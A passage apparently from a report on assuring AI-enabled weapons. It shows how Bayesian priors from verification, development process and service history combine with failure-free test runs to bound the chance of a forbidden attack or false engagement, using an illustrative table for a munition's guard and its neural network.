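### How defence testers use earlier information

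Defence analysts have already used Bayesian models to combine results from developmental and operational tests of the US Army's Stryker, a family of wheeled armoured vehicles. This works well when equipment breaks down fairly often, because each test phase then yields a failure rate and the analysts can estimate how the two differ. If a munition had no false engagements in either phase, the assessor would have to assume how its performance on the test range relates to its performance on the battlefield. Such an assumption proved badly wrong for the M85 bomblet.

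For AI-enabled weapons, neither Directive 3000.09 nor the notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority appears to set rules for justifying a prior. DARPA has supported work on how to justify one, including Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report.

### The munition and its guard

The doubts assigned to the four sources in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and an assessor would have to defend each figure. The guard's doubts are those given earlier, grouped by the source that best addresses them. The network's service record is that of the earlier fleet, which was equivalent to about 1,000 failure-free demands and so supported a limit of 1 in 330.

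| Source | Guard | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Tools or machine model wrong: 2.5% | No usable limit |
| Development process | Reviewed specification still wrong: 5% | No failure rate follows |
| Service history | Surrounding code undermines the guard: 2.5% | Limit of 1 in 330 wrong: 10% |
| Earlier version | Not used | New network worse than the old: 10% |
| Total doubt | 10% | 20% |
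| Resulting prior | 90% for perfection | 80% for a pfd of at most 1 in 330 |

With this prior and 30,000 failure-free demands on the munition, the guard has at least a 99% chance of blocking every forbidden attack, the same bound as before. If the assessor adds a 5% doubt about the position data, clock and radio link, the fleet has at least a 94% chance of making no forbidden attack. An assessor who completely distrusts the tests can still claim 85% from the prior alone.

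The network's prior is much less useful. If the army wanted only 95% confidence in a pfd of at most 1 in 100, the prior would reduce the number of clean tests needed from 299 to 223. But it is useless for the fleet's actual needs, because it is consistent with a pfd of exactly 1 in 330. Even after 30,000 clean tests, the chance of no false engagement in service is practically zero in the worst case and practically 100% in the best. Salako and Muhammad explain that the gap between two such limits measures how much the result depends on what the assessor left unstated, and here it depends on that almost entirely.

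The developer would do better to present the 30,000 tests without this prior. By the classical method, the tests give 95% confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, if the assumptions hold. Suppose the assessor is willing to treat the remaining 5% as a personal doubt, and adds 10% for tests that did not represent combat, 5% for dependent outcomes and 3% for wrong labels. The assessor has to judge these last three doubts after the clean run, because a clean run is a reason to suspect that the tests were easy. The doubts total 23%, which leaves 77% confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, and at that limit the fleet should expect one false engagement.

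If a developer kept the 80% in the table but attached it to 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 330, the worst-case chance of no false engagement would rise from practically zero to 88%. To justify that change with the same kind of evidence, the developer would need a clean record for the old network equivalent to about 300,000 demands, not 1,000.
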